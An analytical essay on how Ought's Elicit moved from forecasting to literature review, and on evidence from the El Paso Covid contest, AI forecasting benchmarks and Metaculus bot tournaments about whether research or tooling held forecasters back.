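By mid-December Ought had also worked with LessWrong to add interactive predictions to posts, so that readers could give a probability for a yes-or-no question without leaving the page. One user objected that this gave Elicit only bare probabilities, although Ought wanted to learn how people reasoned. jungofthewon replied that forecasters could reuse the predictions to answer new questions, and that the surrounding text might eventually help a machine match forecasts to arguments. But this was speculative, and Byun described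 the project as mostly "a quick experiment". The objection seems right to judge the project by Ought's own aim, because the project made predicting nearly effortless but collected very little reasoning.

### From forecasting to research assistance

In the autumn of 2020, Ought was already planning to automate research for forecasters. It wanted language models to find data sets and base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The models could also suggest factors the forecaster had overlooked, and eventually a complete decomposition of the question for the forecaster to accept or reject. Ought could already extract the data sources and the rules for settling a question from the long descriptions on Metaculus, and thought it was not far from doing something similar with research papers.

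The test version that jungofthewon announced on 16 December implemented part of this plan with GPT-3. Users defined an "action" by giving a few examples of what they wanted, and Elicit could apply it to thousands of publications or data sets. Ready-made actions could find think-tank publications, data sets and existing forecasting questions, or split a vague query into more concrete ones. Ought also asked testers to create actions that would suggest hypotheses or list reasons for and against a claim. Most of these actions would be equally useful to someone who never intended to give a probability.

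By about spring 2021, jungofthewon was describing Elicit as an AI research assistant that let users brainstorm research questions, look for data sets and publications, and create their own search engines. The description didn't mention distributions. Spring 2021 is therefore the best available date for when forecasting stopped being Elicit's main purpose, though the forecasting features may have stayed usable for longer.

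Ought chose literature review because users asked for it. According to Byun on Latent Space, the team spent a few months working alongside researchers and trying out tools, including one for finding experts in a field. Meanwhile, people were signing up on a web page that explained almost nothing about the product. When Ought asked them why, an overwhelming number said they wanted help with literature reviews. The team was reluctant because the task sounded hard, but eventually agreed.

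Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. A user typed a question, such as how the supplement creatine affects cognition, and received a list of claims loosely based on papers, many of which were irrelevant. The team printed bad results and put them on the wall as an incentive to improve. Over time, Elicit gained its own search engine and could extract more details from each paper.

This is good evidence that researchers wanted the new product, but weaker evidence about what had held forecasters back. The people asking for literature reviews came from many academic fields, and most presumably had no interest in forecasting. Ought had found a larger group of people with a research problem, but this didn't show that research was the main problem for forecasters.

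Ought kept its older idea of breaking reasoning into pieces. In the August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought used the example of checking whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit could ask about each group separately. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer that last question and point to the relevant words, and a person can check the answer in seconds. In forecasting, by contrast, the last step of a decomposition is often a probability that no paragraph contains, as in Alex Beal's forecast about *Roe v. Wade*.

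### Elicit after Ought

Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023. Latent Space reported that it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and raised $9 million from investors. Some investors the founders approached had doubted that researchers had money to spend and suggested building a legal assistant instead.

As of 2026, Stuhlmüller is Elicit's chief executive. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller* describes the company as currently focused on the life sciences, where it helps researchers and analysts combine evidence for important decisions. In June, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, the founders discussed world models that would make evidence and causes easier to inspect. In August, on KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), Byun discussed whether an AI that connects large amounts of research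 could make discoveries people would miss.

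## Evidence on what held forecasting back

### The El Paso contest

In the spring of 2020 Ought tried Ergo on a practical problem, the spread of Covid-19 in El Paso County, Texas. The county has about 850,000 people, and health officials in places of that size often couldn't get reliable models in time to plan. Metaculus wrote about a dozen questions with administrators at the local campus of the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center, who wanted help making decisions.

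The administrators received the crowd's answers as a set of charts, Metaculus' *Covid-19 predictions for TTUHSC El Paso*. Some gave probability distributions for the date of the peak and the number of new infections that day and over the following week or so. Others covered the number of patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators at the worst point. Metaculus warned that the charts could lag behind the news because forecasters updated their predictions by hand. A forecaster with an Ergo model could have rerun the model instead.

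Metaculus also offered prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250 for models. Entrants had until 6 May to post their predictions publicly, explain what went into them, and make the method easy to transfer to other cities of 250,000 to a million people. The work had to be open-source or easy to reproduce, and moderators would also consider how well each model performed. Metaculus said it would try to provide tools for moving distributions into and out of the site, as Ergo did, so at least one platform saw the gap that Ought had described.

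Ought's El Paso notebook used part of a model of the county's epidemic to demonstrate several techniques, including decomposition on several levels and ensembling. In decomposition, a forecaster might estimate the number of patients on ventilators from the number in hospital, the share of hospital patients in intensive care, and the share of intensive care patients on ventilators, then break down the number in hospital the same way. Ensembling combines several forecasts of the same quantity. If a model predicts 50 patients and the crowd expects 90, a program can draw half its samples from each forecast so that the result reflects the disagreement.

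The notebook also used lognormal distributions and the beta-binomial distribution, which suits counts whose underlying rate is uncertain. Suppose 6 of a county's first 20 hospital patients needed intensive care, and the forecaster started out thinking every rate equally likely. The expected rate is then (6 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 32%, so the forecast for the next 100 patients centres on 32. If the rate were known to be exactly 32%, the standard deviation would be about 5 patients. The beta-binomial gives about 11 because it allows for the small sample behind the rate, so a hospital that treated the rate as known would be far too confident about how many beds it needed.

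The final standings in Metaculus' *Contests* list 39 players. The accounts "oughtpublic" and "ought" came 9th and 10th with 192 and 176 points, while the winner had 308. These ranks are less impressive than they sound, because 15 of the 39 players answered only one or two questions and had little chance to collect points. Among the eleven accounts that answered all eight questions, "oughtpublic" came ninth.

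None of this isolates Ergo's effect. The README's example program logs in as "ought", so that account's forecasts may well have come through the library, but the standings don't show which forecasts came from a model, an Ergo notebook or somebody's intuition. Other players may have used Ergo too, and Ought's forecasters might have scored higher or lower without it. A fair test would have been to ask each forecaster for a prediction before and after building a model, or to give Ergo to a random half of them.

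Ought claimed that human judgment beat purely quantitative models in the El Paso series. The standings can't confirm this, for the same reason, and they don't list the winners of the model prizes. The claim is plausible, though, given results from other outbreaks. People's forecasts of Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland consistently beat an aggregate of the available models. In the 2022 mpox outbreak, the combined judgment of human forecasters beat three computational models at two to eight weeks ahead, although a model that carried the latest figure forward did better at one week. If Ought was right about El Paso, that is evidence against relying on a model alone, but not against Ergo's approach of combining models with judgment, which the contest never tested separately.

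### Who wanted the tools

Ergo attracted little visible interest. Ecosyste.ms' *oughtinc / ergo*, an automated record of the project, listed 104 stars (which programmers give to bookmark a project or show approval) and 23 forks (copies they can change) in May 2024. Ought reported that by August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 were using it each month.

The gap is huge, but stars are an unreliable measure of use. Somebody could run an Ergo notebook every day without starring the project, and many people who star a project probably never run it. The two products also had different audiences. By 2022 Elicit was useful to almost anybody who read scientific papers, whereas Ergo was for people who made forecasts and could program in Python. There were never many people who did both. Even a contest held mid-pandemic with cash prizes for models had only 39 players in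 its standings.

ICE, Ought's later tool for debugging programs built from calls to a language model, is a closer comparison to Ergo because it was also free code for programmers. By March 2026, Ought's GitHub page showed 563 stars for ICE and 108 for Ergo. But ICE benefited from a boom in language models, so its lead doesn't show that forecasters had no use for better infrastructure.

Squiggle and squigglepy are successors to the modelling side of Ergo. They do roughly what Ergo's interval functions did, but don't connect to a prediction platform. Squiggle, the language Stuhlmüller praised, lets people write an uncertain quantity as a range, such as "10 to 100", and squigglepy brings similar features to Python.

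That connection did eventually find users among people who build AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on a Metaculus tournament with 274 bots. Metaculus now gives bot makers a template, and each bot has to do the tasks Ergo automated, from loading a question to submitting a forecast. Some of this demand is for the prize money, but 274 bots is still far more than the five regular users Stuhlmüller had wanted a successor to Ergo to have.

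The most likely explanation is that a bot also does the research and reasoning, which Ergo's users had to do themselves. This fits Ought's later view of the bottleneck, but other explanations are possible, because Metaculus also maintains its own tools now and Ergo never got past an early stage. Star counts can't separate these explanations, but records of how many people tried Ergo, how many came back and why the others gave up would help.

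### Taking search away

A researcher can remove an AI forecaster's search tool, leave everything else the same, and see how much worse its forecasts get. This experiment would be difficult with people. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

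Early results cast doubt on the idea that research was the bottleneck. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news by a fixed procedure, but other researchers found at about the same time that search made no difference or even reduced accuracy. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses several AI agents that choose their own searches, each building on the last. A supervising agent then resolves the agents' disagreements.

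On ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, this kind of search improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. A fixed set of three queries to a weaker search service barely improved it, to 0.1217, so the earlier researchers may have been using poor search. Search helped much more on 64 live prediction markets in August 2025, improving the score from 0.3609 to 0.1002, slightly better than the markets' own 0.1111. The system made these forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so it can't have found the answers online.

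A score of 0.36 is worse than always forecasting 50%, which means the model was often confidently wrong. Presumably it assumed the world hadn't changed since its training ended. This limits what we can infer about people from the experiment. A human forecaster in 2020 who did no research still knew there was a pandemic, so taking search away from an AI removes more information than cutting a person's research time.

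Another comparison by Alur and colleagues comes close to testing Ought's two views against each other. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, they supplied the market price, access to search, both or neither. Supplying the price resembles what Ergo did when it passed a community distribution to a model.

| Brier score | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
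| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price lowered the model's score by 11 or 12% (lower is better), and search lowered it by about 27%. Each helped by about that much whether or not the model had the other, so research helped more than access to the crowd, but access was still useful after the research was done. This is a better result for Ergo than Ought's own account would suggest. The price alone scored 0.096, and the model without search would have done better by copying it. The comparison overstates the value of infrastructure in one respect, because the price already reflected the traders' own research. The exact percentages are also uncertain, since there were only 76 questions.

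Newer models still forecast better with search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions to eight models as if the date were 1 July 2026 and let them consult only material published before then. Search improved all eight, and it lowered the Brier score of the most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, from about 0.209 to 0.173 (converted from the paper's index). Without search, every model was less accurate than the market on the 54 questions that had a matching one, but with search the best three were slightly more accurate than the market.

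Models that read more pages tended to gain more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83. How accurate a model was without search had little to do with its gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than half as much as Kimi K3, which was among the models that read the most. This is what one would expect if research were the bottleneck, though eight models is a small sample and models that read more may differ in other ways.

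Ye, Dineen and colleagues found something similar in *Hindcast* (2026), where search improved eight of nine models. However, *Hindcast* kept only markets where Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won, as Wang and colleagues point out, so searching those posts was almost bound to help.

### When finding the facts isn't enough

Ought's explanation paired research with reasoning, but a forecaster can have one without the other. Wang and colleagues counted the questions on which the models did worse, on average, than a forecaster who always said 50%. Search brought the models above that baseline on 41 questions and dropped them below it on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the total, they did worse than the baseline with or without search.

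Some of these failures came from weighing the evidence badly. Several models gave more weight to a launch window relayed on social media than to a newer official statement. Others applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. In another case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models treated the few dissenters as an unlikely extreme. More searching would mostly have turned up similar forecasts.

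Search helped little with geopolitical questions, and some average results were worse with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. This complicates Ought's account, because Elicit's founders recalled discovering the research bottleneck while working on geopolitical questions. People may have had trouble finding useful material about an invasion of Taiwan because so little of it existed.

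Thinking for longer without new evidence can also make forecasts less accurate. In *FutureSim* (2026), Goel, Chandak and colleagues replayed world events to GPT-5.5 and let it revise its forecasts as time passed. When it revised them without new evidence, it became increasingly confident and ended up less accurate than a simple reference forecast. A single search was not enough to prevent this, and the model needed to alternate between searching and reconsidering.

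### Adding an explicit model

The best recent evidence for Ergo's approach comes from *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary AI forecaster searches the web, discusses the evidence in prose and then gives a probability. Cao and colleagues instead made the AI choose a quantitative model, look up the inputs and run the calculation in code. For questions about whether a share price would pass a threshold, the AI usually chose a lognormal distribution, which Ergo also provided.

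This calculation gives a base probability, p₀. The AI then looks for considerations that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier, above 1 if it makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The multipliers apply to the odds:

o = p₀/(1 − p₀) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, and the final probability is o/(1 + o).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 40%, which is odds of 0.67. Good news with a multiplier of 1.5 raises the odds to 1, or 50%, and a mild worry with a multiplier of 0.8 then lowers them to 0.8, or 44%. This resembles the qualitative adjustments that Ought planned for Ergo but never built. The method assumes that the considerations are independent, so the AI has to merge any that share a cause.

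With GPT-5.4 forecasting in both cases, the explicit method improved the Brier score from 0.1342 to 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.1028 to 0.0870 on those from its competitor Kalshi. Both versions could search, so research alone can't explain the difference. On Polymarket, the gain was about 21% for cryptocurrencies but less than 1% for sports. Cao and colleagues don't report separate results for politics or law, so it's unclear whether the method would help with a question like Alex Beal's about *Roe v. Wade*, where every input is a judgment.

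A smaller experiment tested whether the AI should choose its model before or after searching for the inputs. When it chose the model first, it made 11.7 searches per question and its base probability scored 0.0802. When it searched first, it made 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882. The sample was only 37 events, but the result makes sense, since a forecaster who has written down a model knows which numbers are missing. If this holds for people, a modelling tool can make research more efficient, and Ought was wrong to treat the tools and the research as such separate problems.

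But the AI also decided what to include in the model, which Ergo left to the forecaster, and AI still makes mistakes at this. In a check of stock forecasts, 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction. News of a ceasefire with Iran was a main cause of a market rally. The AI often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summaries but included it as a factor in only about half of the relevant forecasts.

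### What separates one bot from another

Bot tournaments are messier evidence because the entrants differ in many ways at once. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses up to May, found that over the first four tournaments the biggest difference between bots was which AI model they ran on. Simple bots with the newest models reached the top five. All entrants had access to the same questions and could submit in the same way, so they differed mainly in the quality of their thinking.

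After most entrants had switched to the best models, other differences between bots became noticeable. In an autumn 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, those who used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among the winners, those who calculated base rates rigorously also tended to score higher (0.38). These are correlations among volunteers, and more careful people may both use more sources and calculate base rates rigorously. The choice of search service seems to matter little. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots that ran the same model with different search set-ups scored about the same.

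Infrastructure also matters, mostly because its failures can easily ruin a good forecast. The maker of one leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Several winners found the numerical part of Metaculus's template lacking, and one did better by asking the AI for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles. Ergo's developers had dealt with the same kind of problem when they converted samples into curves.

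Wilson reports that in the latest comparison, in summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They remain stronger as individuals, with four of the ten ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, although all of them could submit forecasts to the platform.

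That last result suggests that bots couldn't have caught up without an interface for reading questions and submitting answers, but that the interface alone would have left them with little worth submitting. The two views are therefore compatible. The evidence for human forecasters in 2020 is more indirect, because nobody ran an experiment comparing the scores of a group given finished research with those of a group given a tool that handled all the modelling and submission, with both working the same number of hours.
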